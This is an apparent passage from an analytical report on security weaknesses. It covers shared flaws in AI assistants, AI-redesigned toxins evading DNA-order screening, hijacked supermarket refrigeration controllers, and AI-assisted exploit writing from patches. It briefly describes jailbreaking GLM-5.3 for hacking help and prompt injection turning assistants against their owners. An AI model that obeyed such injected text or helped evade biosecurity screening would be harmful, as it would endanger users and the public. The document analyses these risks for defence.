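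When attacks that succeeded against one model often succeed against another, that is evidence of shared weaknesses, but it doesn't by itself show that the models have the same flaw. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3% of all attacks work on one model, but 30% of those that have already succeeded against another model do. The second rate is higher partly because the models share weaknesses and partly because an attack that has already succeeded is probably better written than most.

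In Anthropic's tests, however, the simple techniques that usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards never defeated those of Anthropic's own models. This suggests that safeguards can differ enough for an attack to work on one company's model but not another's, although Anthropic is a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer and a determined attacker would try more than simple techniques.

The GLM-5.3 tests also involved a different kind of attacker, one who gets past the safeguards of a model he already has access to so that it will help him hack. This misuse may endanger other people, but it doesn't give him access to every system that runs the model. Prompt injection can expose those systems, because the attacker makes someone else's assistant act against its owner. The competition is therefore more relevant to the argument about mass exposure.

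As with shared libraries, overlapping weaknesses in AI products matter mostly for the worst case. Suppose that companies are split evenly among ten assistants and that any given attack has a 20% chance of working on each. The attack works on two assistants on average, whether or not their weaknesses are related. If the weaknesses are independent, the chance that it works on at least eight is about one in 13,000. If they are identical, the attack has a 20% chance of working on all ten and otherwise works on none.

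Variety among AI assistants gives less protection against an attacker who can write a separate attack for each one. Attacking ten assistants takes ten times the work, but that may be feasible for an attacker with an AI model to help.

Repairing learned behaviour is also less definite than repairing code. If retraining cuts an attack's success rate from 10% to 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer may never be able to call the flaw fixed, so the terms "zero-day" and "n-day" fit learned behaviour poorly.

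### Central correction and downloaded copies

A hosted AI product is much easier to patch than PHP. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak by changing Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Unlike PHP2Shell, EchoLeak therefore never became an n-day that attackers could use against customers who were slow to update.

Central control lets a company deliver repairs to customers sooner, but it does not necessarily reduce the time engineers need to design them. An operator can often switch off a feature or block a known attack within hours, while a complete repair may take much longer. Microsoft took three to five months to fix EchoLeak, depending on the exact dates in January and May, which is longer than PHP's developers took over their fix.

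A mistake or an intruder at the operator can also affect every customer at once. In October, an attacker exploited a similar position at LiteLLM by taking over the process that produced releases for everyone. The company's enterprise customers were unaffected because they got their copies from a separate, private registry.

The developer of a downloaded model can publish a better version but can't make anyone switch to it. A company that has trained its copy further may have to repeat that work on the new version, then test whether its products still behave as before. Some owners will never switch, especially if the model runs inside equipment they rarely update, such as machinery with AI controls.

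The owner of an old model can still make it less dangerous by stopping it from reading outside messages, requiring a person to approve its actions, or blocking it from sending data out. These changes leave the learned weakness in place but limit what an attacker can do with it. The owner can make them without the developer's help if they know about the weakness and still have someone who can change the system.

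The March attack on LiteLLM did the most widespread documented harm of the cases described here, and it required neither a flaw in a model nor a prompt injection. That may change as companies give assistants more access to their data. For now, the evidence of large common-cause failures in AI products comes mainly from the ordinary software around the models. Flaws in the models themselves are known mostly from tests and from researchers who reported them before any known attack used them.

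## Biological safeguards: the blind spot in DNA-order screening

Researchers, not attackers, also found the flaw that people have called the first biological zero-day. In 2023, two Microsoft scientists used AI to redesign toxins on a computer, and the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders often failed to recognise the new versions. Several of these programs had the same weakness because they worked in much the same way. The scientists handled the flaw much as software researchers handle a serious bug. Someone who gets a sequence past a check is still far from having a weapon. However, many of the world's suppliers may not check orders at all.

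### How suppliers check an order

Scientists who need a gene often order it from a company that builds DNA to a customer's specification and ships it within days. A gene typically holds the instructions for a protein, a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what it does. Ricin and some other toxins are proteins, so a malicious customer might try to order the gene for one.

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that in synthesis screening, suppliers compare the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other "sequences of concern", then review anything that matches too closely. They compare both the DNA and the protein it would produce. They separately check who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

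Sequence checks work well for known threats. NIST sent the makers of several screening tools a blinded set of dangerous and harmless sequences. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool flagged more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and correctly classified more than 97% of the whole set.

DNA-order screening can only catch a dangerous sequence that resembles one already in its database. But quite different chains of amino acids can fold into similar shapes, and a protein may still work after many of its amino acids have changed. Plagiarism software that looks for copied phrases can similarly miss a paraphrased essay, which is why Microsoft called its study the Paraphrase Project.

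### The Paraphrase Project

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at the company, started with 72 proteins under legal control, including ricin and botulinum toxin. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that they used open-source design software to generate more than 70,000 variants. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they aimed to preserve each protein's structure and its active sites, the parts that do its chemical work, while rewriting the rest of the chain. Nobody made the variants in a laboratory.

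The screening software did badly. Ticong reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants and that detection of ricin variants sometimes fell to zero. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), which announced the results in *Science*, concluded that existing tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by the same team, says slightly more precisely that "not all" the tools could do so, which implies that some already could.

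Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and others to fix the screening flaw. The group took its procedures from the emergency teams that handle serious software flaws. Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes one of the screening tools, worked on the new detection methods and pressed his colleagues on whom they could safely tell. The paper came out on 2 October 2025, after the patches. A third party controls access to the most sensitive data.

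Most accounts of the project report 97% detection after the patch. That figure is an average across the tools, and it covers only the variants that scored as more likely to work like the natural protein on computer measures. Ticong gives an average of 72% across all the variants. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* says that the patched software missed about 3% of variants, but that is true only of the more likely subset, and the software missed about 28% of the whole set.

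Which figure matters more depends on whether the missed variants would still be toxic. Flagging a redesigned toxin that no longer works wastes a reviewer's time, so it was sensible to concentrate on the variants more likely to work. But a computer sorted the variants, and the 97% figure would not count any toxic protein it wrongly dismissed.

An average across tools can also hide a weak one. If three tools catch everything and a fourth catches 88%, the average is 97%, but a supplier that runs only the fourth still misses 12%. Michael Cohen, a researcher at UC Berkeley, called the test weak and said of the repaired software, "Their patched tools fail a lot", according to Fudzilla. That description is fair for a catch rate of 72% but much less so for 97%.

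### Whether the redesigned proteins would work

Jon Arizti Sanz, a biosecurity researcher who was not involved in the study, told The Tech (2025) that it was among the first to offer "really clear evidence" that AI-assisted design can produce proteins that current screening cannot detect. That evidence concerns detection, and a protein that nobody has made may not work. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall calls laboratory work an important reality check, but says it would be tricky because treaties against biological weapons might forbid making the toxins.

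Researchers can avoid this problem by redesigning harmless proteins and testing whether they still work. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* and found that AI-designed variants did not necessarily keep the original protein's activity, even when their predicted structure was similar. They concluded that current design systems could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and escaped screening. A good score on the computer measures behind the 97% figure therefore does not guarantee that a protein works.

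"Reliably" does not rule out an occasional success. To find one, somebody would have to make and test candidates, and Ikonomova and colleagues found that testing takes significant time, technical skill and resources. Testing a software exploit is much easier. Anyone writing an exploit for PHP can install a copy and try the exploit hundreds of times in an afternoon.

Horvitz and Wittmann, who raised the alarm, also co-wrote the laboratory study that provides the best evidence that the danger was limited. That counts in their favour, though an independent replication would be useful. The result also dates from 2025, and design software is improving.

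### The follow-up on four patched tools

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues gave four patched tools only pieces of the redesigned genes, a harder test because a short piece leaves less to compare. A 2024 US government framework calls for tools to recognise dangerous pieces 200 nucleotides long (nucleotides are the letters of DNA, and three of them specify one amino acid). It recommends that tools recognise pieces as short as 50 nucleotides by October 2026.

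Two of the four tools worked well on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes. The third missed too many dangerous sequences, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Upgraded versions of those two did better.

The study scored each tool with a measure called Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes account of both kinds of mistake:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

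TP is the number of dangerous sequences that the tool flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of harmless sequences it lets through, and FP is the number it flags by mistake. A perfect tool scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

For pieces of 50 nucleotides, the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8. In a test with 100 dangerous sequences and 100 harmless ones, a tool that caught 90 of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 10 of the harmless ones would score 0.8. A tool would score 0.5 if it caught 75 and wrongly flagged 25, or if it caught only 40 and wrongly flagged none, though the second tool would miss 60 dangerous sequences rather than 25. A supplier choosing a tool therefore needs to know both error rates and which tool they belong to, but the published results identify the tools only by number and letter.

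The sample made the test easier by including only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when given the whole sequence. The results therefore show that when the tools recognise a gene, dividing it up seldom hides it from the better ones, but not how the tools would do on the variants that most of them had already missed.

Detection also fell as the pieces became less similar to natural ones, as expected, because the software works by comparison. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the patched tools are effective against today's widely used design software. They also say that a program able to design working proteins with hardly any resemblance to natural ones would make the tools ineffective, though current programs appear largely incapable of this. How long the patch remains effective depends on progress in protein design, which the makers of screening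 software don't control.

### Screening by function

The longer-term proposal is to predict what a protein does instead of checking what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is possible because working proteins are rare. With 20 kinds of amino acid, there are more than 10⁹⁷ possible chains of 75. Even for a simple task such as binding to another molecule, fewer than one chain in 10¹¹ may work. Those that do must fold properly and hold certain parts in the right place. These requirements leave patterns that an AI model can learn, perhaps even in proteins that have never existed in nature.

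Working out everything an unfamiliar protein might do is very hard, but Abel and colleagues point out that a supplier only needs to determine whether it can confidently rule out one particular harmful function. A small model trained on a single family of toxins could clear an order, flag it as probably harmful, or mark it as uncertain. An expert would review any order the model didn't clear.

They would begin with toxins, because scientists have studied for decades how these proteins work. The proteins that dangerous viruses use to enter cells would come next. Harder cases, such as proteins that interfere with the immune system, would wait until there is more data.

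False alarms are one obstacle. If a supplier runs 50 specialist models and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless orders, together they could hold up about 40% of its legitimate orders (1 − 0.99⁵⁰, assuming the models err independently). Suppliers would probably not accept that, and Abel and colleagues suggest that broader models may eventually have to replace many narrow ones.

The training data is a problem too, because a record of which changes leave a toxin working would help the people screening is meant to stop. Short pieces of DNA may also contain too little information about function. If so, suppliers would have to look at the rest of the order and at the customer. Some screening tools already include elements of function prediction, but according to Wittmann and colleagues, no system built around function prediction was ready for operational use in July 2026.

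### Whether "zero-day" is the right word

The flaw was a zero-day by software defenders' definition, because the makers of the screening tools had no fix and at first didn't know they needed one. The researchers told them about it privately, and the fix went out before the details were public. Horvitz imagined screening software that receives regular patches in the background, as Windows does. In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, he says he expects such problems to persist, including in areas of biology beyond proteins.

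Microsoft concedes that the analogy "isn't perfect" because the team was looking for flaws before anyone exploited them rather than patching an active breach. That difference is small, since researchers also find and fix many software zero-days before any known attack, including EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot.

A better reason for caution is that a working exploit for PHP2Shell immediately gives an attacker control of a server, whereas someone who gets a redesigned sequence past a supplier has only DNA, which may not produce a working protein. Evading the check is more like getting a suspicious attachment past an email filter than taking over the computer.

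The patch also reaches fewer of the places that need it. Every owner of a vulnerable server could install PHP's fix once it was released, even if many were slow to do so. A supplier that hasn't updated its screening tool similarly has an n-day it could patch, but a supplier that doesn't screen has no tool to update. Microsoft says companies have adopted the patches globally but doesn't say how many.

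Biological harm can't be undone. The owner of a compromised server can often wipe it and restore a backup, but a screening patch stops only future orders, not the use of DNA that has already shipped. Nobody can bring back a person who has died or recall a virus that has begun to spread. Toxins such as ricin do not pass from person to person, which limits the damage a single successful attack could do, so screening for virus genes matters more than screening for toxin genes.

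The two fields also differ in how many people attempt attacks. PHP2Shell drew tens of thousands of attempts in 45 minutes. By contrast, James Diggans, head of biosecurity at the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, told Michigan Public that his company had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years and that the number of people attempting misuse "may be very close to zero". This is reassuring, but Diggans can count only the orders that somebody noticed, not those that were successfully disguised.

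### The ordinary gaps

Some critics think that redesigned proteins are a distraction from simpler failures. Their best evidence is a test by Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), who ordered material related to the 1918 influenza virus. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material they should have questioned. The virus is natural and well known, so obtaining the material did not require using AI to design a protein missing from the databases.

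Membership of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's screening body, made little difference. Twelve of its 13 members in the test shipped the material, as did 24 of the other 25 suppliers. According to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026), the consortium replied that the system had worked as intended. If so, the fault lies in what the rules require of suppliers, and better software alone would not correct it.

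Many suppliers may not follow any such rules. Zakaria and colleagues cite a count in which only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, about one in ten, had screening that an outsider could identify. The true share may be higher, because some companies may screen without advertising it. The count also gives a small local laboratory the same weight as a large exporter, so it doesn't show what share of orders go unchecked. But a buyer with bad intentions can get around strict suppliers by ordering from lax ones.

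The objection is right about the present. On this evidence, ordinary gaps are easier to use than redesigned proteins, which may not even work. It doesn't follow that the work on redesigned proteins was wasted, because each gap limits what people gain by closing the other. Zakaria and colleagues argue that the two compound, and some simple arithmetic supports them:

share of dangerous orders stopped = share that go to suppliers that screen × share that screening catches

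To use invented figures, if half of dangerous orders went to suppliers that screen, and screening caught 60% of those, 30% of all dangerous orders would be stopped. Better software that catches 97% would raise this to 48.5%, while getting every supplier to use the old software would raise it to 60%. Doing both would stop 97%, a gain of 67 percentage points, compared with 48.5 points for the two separate gains added together. This calculation assumes that buyers don't choose suppliers to avoid screening. If they do, better software achieves very little until nearly every supplier uses it.

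Competition works against that. A supplier that screens pays for software and expert reviewers and sometimes delays an order, so one that doesn't can be cheaper and faster. Laws could remove this advantage. According to Zakaria and colleagues, by June 2026 the European Union and New Zealand had proposals to make screening compulsory. The US Congress was considering a similar bill, and Britain relied on voluntary guidance. Many other countries had hardly discussed the subject, and suppliers there had no national rules to follow even if they wanted to screen.

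Some experts doubt that safeguards should focus on DNA orders. Cohen dismissed orders as a choke point, while Adam Clore, of the supplier Integrated DNA Technologies, called them the most practical bottleneck, according to Fudzilla. Both could be right, since the most practical place for a check may still let some threats through. Stanford's Drew Endy told reporters he had a larger worry, that focusing on software flaws may distract from states' secret weapons programmes. A government with its own laboratories may not need a commercial supplier.

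Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the premises, so no supplier checks the order. Diggans notes in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that a 2023 US executive order encourages the makers of these machines to screen their customers. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, proposes building protections into the AI design software itself. That might work for programs that a company runs on its own servers. But the Paraphrase Project used open-source programs, and as with open-weight language models, nobody can add a safeguard to copies that people have already downloaded.

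## Physical infrastructure: slow repair and physical consequences

Old software that nobody can recall also runs much of the world's physical equipment. The controller on a pump or freezer may stay in place for decades, and its owner may not think of it as a computer. In October 2026, attackers took over such controllers and heated the freezers of hundreds of French supermarkets overnight. No public evidence shows they needed a zero-day. They appear to have relied on outdated software, factory passwords and controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, so the case supports the premise about slow repair much more than the one about newly found flaws.

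### Why repairs take so long

An office computer can install an update overnight and restart before anyone needs it. Operational technology is harder to update because it usually has to keep running, as Kevin Tellier of the French security firm Synacktiv explains in Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*. Some refrigeration systems also need a technician to plug a USB stick into every device. For a hypothetical chain with 300 stores and ten devices in each, a technician would have to do this 3,000 times for a single update.

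A failed update is also more serious at a water plant than on a laptop, because the plant may have to stop if its controller won't restart. Operators therefore often wait for a planned shutdown to install updates. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* calls the risk of interrupting an industrial process a serious objection to faster patching.

Sometimes new software is only part of the repair. Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (2026) reports that the head of Sabcobel, a Belgian company that installs industrial refrigeration, said a thorough fix for the weakness behind the attacks also required physical changes to the units.

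Other devices never get a fix. BeyondMachines' *Armis Labs reports multiple vulnerabilities in Copeland refrigeration and HVAC infrastructure* describes ten critical flaws in two generations of Copeland controllers. Owners of the newer E3 can install an update, but Copeland no longer issues security patches for the older E2. If controllers last 20 years, their makers support them for ten, and owners replace them at a steady rate, half of those in service at any time have no support.

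The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will help only partly. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) explains that manufacturers will have to handle flaws and ship updates during a support period they declare. Most of these duties don't begin until December 2027, and equipment can easily outlast the support period.

### What stands between a flaw and physical damage

To spoil food or wreck a turbine through a flaw in a controller, an attacker has to reach the controller, which may be on a network with no internet connection. The attacker also has to know the process well enough to tell which change would do harm, since the same valve number may refer to different valves at two chemical plants. Even then, protective equipment such as a relief valve or a mechanical cut-out may prevent damage regardless of the controller's commands, or staff may notice and take over by hand.

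In 2017, attackers tried to defeat the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. Their malware, known as Triton, exploited a zero-day vulnerability in the controllers. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, so the attack did not lead to an explosion or a leak.

These barriers protect best when they don't depend on one another. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting past each of the four. If they are independent, his chance of getting past them all is one in 10,000. But if the controller he has taken over also runs the alarms, the temperature limits and the keypad that staff use, protective equipment and manual operation may fail along with it. If both do, his chance rises to one in 100.

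Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic* (2026) reports an analysis of an attack on a commercial refrigeration site on 2 November 2026. The analysis was by Ransom-ISAC, a group that studies cyberattacks. Intruders logged in to one controller, read the settings of 31 devices and made 743 changes, including target temperatures of 110°C and 150°C. They also sent commands to silence alarms and lock the local keypads. The log doesn't show how hot the equipment became or whether any food was lost.

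A freezer never needs a target of 150°C, so a limit that the controller cannot override would have made that command harmless. Five US agencies now recommend such limits in the devices the controller commands, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). They also warn that staff may no longer be able to see the real temperatures, and that people could fall ill from food or medicine that had warmed without anyone knowing.

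### The French supermarkets

Supermarkets connect their refrigeration to the internet so that maintenance firms can monitor and adjust it remotely. On the night of 11 October, attackers used that access to force units into defrosting, a normal function that melts ice by briefly warming the equipment. Temperatures reportedly reached 50°C, and fires broke out in several stores, according to National Herald's *Fridges reach 50°C as cyberattack hits hundreds of French supermarkets*.

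France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, told Parliament that the cyberattack on refrigeration systems had affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets but posed no risk to food supplies (Associated Press, in The Korea Times, *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets, French gov't says*, 2026). The chains' own early counts total roughly 500 stores: at least 300 at Intermarché and Netto, about 100 at Coopérative U, 80 at Carrefour and about 25 at Monoprix. E.Leclerc gave no exact number, and independent shops may account for some of the difference.

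Neither figure is a count of stores that lost food. Coopérative U later said that the attack had affected 80 of its 2,000 stores and that most of those 80 had kept their refrigeration working. But Intermarché's chief executive thought losses nationwide could reach tens of millions of euros in a single day.

A second wave of attacks on the night of 1 November struck more than 100 shops and other retail sites in at least ten more European countries, according to Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42 (IntelFusions, *Over 5,000 fridge systems still exposed after store attacks*, 2026). That night, cold rooms at three French blood banks also warmed up after someone compromised a company that supplied their refrigeration equipment. Unit 42 knew of no evidence that any blood products had spoiled. Two pro-Russian groups claimed responsibility for the supermarket attacks, but investigators have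 not confirmed the claim or linked the blood bank incidents to the others.

### Whether the attackers used a zero-day

Officials have described the weakness differently. In the first French alert, *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), CERT-FR named no particular vulnerability and criticised the exposure of management interfaces to the internet. A source close to the prime minister told Reuters that the national cyber agency had identified a vulnerability in software from Danfoss, the Danish company that made many of the controllers. In Britain, the cyber minister spoke of "known vulnerabilities", while the head of the National Cyber Security Centre said the French fridges had been online with default passwords, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026).

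All of these accounts could be true, because the stores had different controllers in different states of repair. Tom's Guide's *Cyberattaque des frigos de supermarchés* reports that, according to Danfoss, some affected models no longer received updates, while others were still supported but their owners had not updated them.

| Affected equipment | Type of weakness | What the owner could do |
|---|---|---|
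| Danfoss AK-SM 800 and AK-SC 355, no longer supported | Probably a forever day, if attackers used a software flaw | Disconnect or replace the controller |
| Danfoss AK-SM 800A, supported but not updated | Probably an n-day | Install the newer software |
| Any controller that still had its factory password | An insecure setting | Change the password and restrict access |

Tellier says Danfoss had already patched similar flaws that Synacktiv had reported three years earlier. The security firm Claroty then found three more flaws in the AK-SM 800A, which Danfoss fixed in software version 4.3.1, and 23 in Copeland's XWEB Pro controllers, according to Refindustry's *Danfoss, Copeland and Trane address controller security vulnerabilities*. Claroty published its Danfoss research in August 2026, two months before the attack.

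That timing is suggestive, but Claroty's technical director declined to link the flaws to the French attack. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Une cyberattaque contre les systèmes frigorifiques paralyse des centaines de supermarchés français* also found no public proof of a link. CISA later listed three Danfoss flaws as exploited, but the listing doesn't show that anyone used them in France.

The Ransom-ISAC case from November is clearer, because the intruders logged in with the factory administrator password. Nicole Carignan of the security firm Darktrace said of the wider attacks that "Nobody broke into these refrigeration systems with a zero-day". She is probably right, but in early November Unit 42 still considered it unconfirmed how the attackers got in. It may remain unconfirmed at many stores, because some operational technology keeps no usable logs, as MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats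 to Refrigeration Systems* notes.

### AI that finds flaws in infrastructure

Officials and security specialists saw no sign that the attackers had used AI, and Tellier thought a 15-year-old could have done it. AI would save an attacker little work on targets this easy, so it may have a larger effect on systems that few people have the expertise to examine.

One such system is the core of a 5G mobile network, a set of programs that checks which devices may connect and manages their connections. *DRISHTI* (Ramachandran, Csikor and Divakaran, 2026) describes an audit of two open-source cores, Open5GS and free5GC. Anthropic's Claude Opus models read the code and drafted tests, while people decided what mattered, built the test network and made the final checks.

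The audit produced three findings. The first was a flaw, since fixed, that could crash part of Open5GS before any login. The second was a flaw that let a rogue base station exhaust the memory of the free5GC program that registers devices, which then failed within 6.2 seconds. The third was a faulty repair in free5GC, whose developers had stopped an earlier crash and added a backup check, but coding errors kept that check from running before a device had logged in.

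The method grew out of another incomplete repair, in which Ramachandran and colleagues patched a single mistake in free5GC but the program still failed under stress. A search for the same pattern found 89 possible matches, 45 of which were real. A device could reach eight of them before logging in. Elsewhere in the program, 304 pieces of code relied on one faulty routine, so correcting it could protect them all.

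Candidate flaws were easy to find but hard to check, because a tester has to imitate the phones, the radio network and the core network, and may need to consult more than 13,000 technical specifications. Attackers face some of the same difficulties. They also need a way to deliver the attack, which for the memory flaw means a rogue base station that can communicate with the core.

If a core fails, devices may be unable to start new connections, and some of these networks carry emergency, industrial or utility traffic. Another product, Ella Core, reuses free5GC's libraries, so it inherits their flaws. But large public carriers mostly buy their cores from commercial suppliers, so the audit doesn't show that national networks have the same weaknesses.

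Evidence about other kinds of equipment is thinner. Mayoral-Vilches cites a March 2026 test in which an AI agent broke into three consumer robots and found flaws that affected whole fleets. His company, Alias Robotics, works in robot security and developed the agent. Results from consumer robots are also a poor guide to power station controllers. Security researchers found the Danfoss and Copeland flaws, apparently by conventional methods, with no AI system credited in the public accounts.

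### AI that operates equipment

Companies also use AI to help run equipment, such as by predicting when a pump will fail or suggesting how to save energy. In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies ask operators to learn how AI can fail, decide whether a particular use justifies the added risk, test and govern the system, and make sure that people can oversee it and that it can fail safely.

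How much harm a model can do depends mainly on what it controls. An operator can reject a bad suggestion from a model that only advises, but if the model changes settings directly, a mistake or a hidden instruction in its data could have the same effect as an intruder at the controls. The limits that US agencies recommend for refrigeration would also help, because a freezer that cannot be set to 50°C is safe from that command whether a criminal or a model sends it.

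The guidance also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. They would then be less able to operate it manually, which matters most once the other barriers have failed.

### How far the damage could spread

Shops in a dozen countries could lose food in two nights partly because they had bought controllers from the same few makers. The French authorities named only four product families. According to Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe*, the security firm Forescout counted nearly 13,000 vulnerable refrigeration systems in 99 countries. Unit 42 counted just over 5,000 systems in early November. Its count covers only the manufacturers the French authorities had named, but it includes any device reachable from the internet, vulnerable or not.

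Remote management can concentrate the risk further, as it did for the blood banks when a single supplier's systems failed. But it can also offer protection, as in Sweden, where the ICA stores affected were a few connected outside the chain's central network.

Manual operation becomes less useful when many sites need it at once. A technician took two hours to regain control of a refrigeration unit at a butcher's shop in Athens, and the meat survived. At one Stockholm store, an attack came at about 2 a.m. and staff noticed only hours later, by which time they had lost everything. If 200 shops called a firm with 20 technicians on the same night, each technician would have ten shops to visit. At two hours per shop, the last repairs would finish after 20 hours, even without travel time, and the food would already have spoiled.

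Power and communications matter even more, because most other infrastructure depends on them. In December 2015, attackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the controls of three regional power companies. In February 2022, an attack on the satellite company Viasat cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, though the turbines' owners did not appear to be the target.

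The same two incidents also give reason to doubt that such attacks easily cause lasting collapse. Ukrainian crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. The German turbines kept generating electricity because they could run without the satellite link.

Differences between installations have also limited the damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, used several zero-days and is thought to have destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It spread to many thousands of other computers without damaging equipment there, because its makers had designed it for the arrangement of machines at that one plant. To do the same to a hundred different factories, attackers would have had to study each one.

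Freezers don't have this protection, because an attacker doesn't need to study a particular shop to know that heating its freezer will ruin the food. The equipment most at risk of mass damage is therefore probably the kind that thousands of owners use for the same simple purpose, with the same controller and the same harmful setting. AI could put more kinds of equipment at risk if it learned unfamiliar processes quickly enough to replace the engineers an attacker now needs, but it has not yet done this in any documented attack.

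Attackers' motives also limit the damage. The security firm SecurityScorecard found hijacked XWEB controllers that were sending spam and relaying other people's internet traffic. It had only low to medium confidence in its overall account, but whoever controlled those devices seems to have wanted computers to use and left the freezers alone.

Owners have also acted quickly when the remedy didn't require new software. The number of exposed controllers in France from the named makers fell 83% between October and early November, from 1,853 to 316. The scanning company Censys measured a 53% fall worldwide across the affected Danfoss and Copeland products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks*. Most of the disconnected controllers probably still have the old software, and will be exposed again if their owners reconnect them in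 the same way.

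## Whether attackers act before repairs are installed

The argument's fourth premise is that attackers usually act before defenders install repairs. Most owners of the exposed French refrigeration controllers took them offline within weeks, but the attackers had needed only one night. The evidence supports the premise for the small share of flaws that attackers use at all, and it did so before AI could find flaws. It is harder to tell whether AI has increased the attackers' lead, because the best-known measures of speed seem to contradict one another.

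### Writing a fix and installing it

Defenders have to act before attackers do at two stages. The first is writing the fix, which starts when someone finds the flaw and ends when the maintainer releases the fix. Until then, an attacker has to find the flaw independently or hear about it through a leak. The second stage is installing the fix, which each owner does separately after the release. If attackers use the flaw on the fifth day after release, a hospital that installed the fix on the third day is protected, but a school that waits a month is still vulnerable.

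Releasing a repair also gives attackers new information. Suppose a program copies a visitor's name into a space that holds 64 characters and never checks the length. The repaired version has one extra line, which rejects longer names. Anyone who compares the two versions can see the new line and guess that a name of 65 characters does something harmful to the old one. A vendor can't prevent this by keeping quiet about the flaw, because attackers need only the two versions.

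Working out an attack from a patch used to be slow, specialist work. Google's explanation, reported in Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, is that this work suits AI because the search covers mainly the old code, the new code and the vendor's notes, whereas a search for a zero-day has to cover a whole program. In demonstrations that Lbath and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview turned public patches into browser exploits within hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 developed attacks against six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out.

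Open-source projects often write the repair in public, so an attacker may be able to study it before owners have a finished release to install.

### When reports arrive faster than repairs

Finding more flaws helps defenders only if somebody has time to deal with them. Faghani treats this as a queue:

change in backlog per week = a − min(B, μ)

Here a is the number of actionable reports that arrive each week, B is the number already waiting, and μ is the most that staff can resolve in a week. If a stays above μ, the backlog keeps growing.

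Suppose a team receives 100 reports a week and can resolve 80. The backlog grows by 20 a week, so after 26 weeks 520 reports are waiting. If staff take them in order, a new report waits 520/80 = 6.5 weeks before anyone resolves it. Even if reports then fell to 60 a week, the team would need another 26 weeks to clear the backlog.

The same condition determines how much extra discovery a team can absorb. A team that receives 40 reports a week and can resolve 80 will keep up if AI doubles the number of reports. If AI triples it to 120, the backlog will grow by 40 reports a week.

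The 6.5-week wait matters less if staff can recognise the dangerous reports and deal with them first. A team could have 520 trivial flaws waiting and still be fairly safe. But sorting takes time too, and Faghani assumes that it gets worse under pressure:

quality of sorting = 1 / (1 + γ(L − 1))

L is the number of reports that arrive divided by the number staff can sort, and γ sets how much overload lowers quality. The formula applies when L is above 1, and otherwise quality is 1. If γ is 1 and a team that can sort 80 reports receives 100, L is 1.25 and quality falls to 0.8. The model divides the danger from each waiting flaw by the quality value, so every flaw in the backlog counts for 25% more.

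Faster attackers also add to the danger because they have longer to use each flaw before it is repaired. In the model, this period is the time defenders take to repair the flaw minus the time attackers take to build an exploit. If repair takes 30 days and an exploit takes 20, attackers have 10 days. If AI makes them four times as fast, the exploit takes 5 days and they have 25. A further tenfold speedup adds only 4.5 days, because only 5 days were left to save. After that, defenders can substantially shorten this period only by repairing faster.

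All of this follows from how Faghani defines the model. The claims about how risk spreads through a company come from simulations of 260 imaginary systems over 70 time steps, with discovery at up to ten times its normal rate. Faghani presents the simulations as a check on the model's behaviour, not a measurement of real companies. Repair rates and connections for a real company would have to come from its own records.

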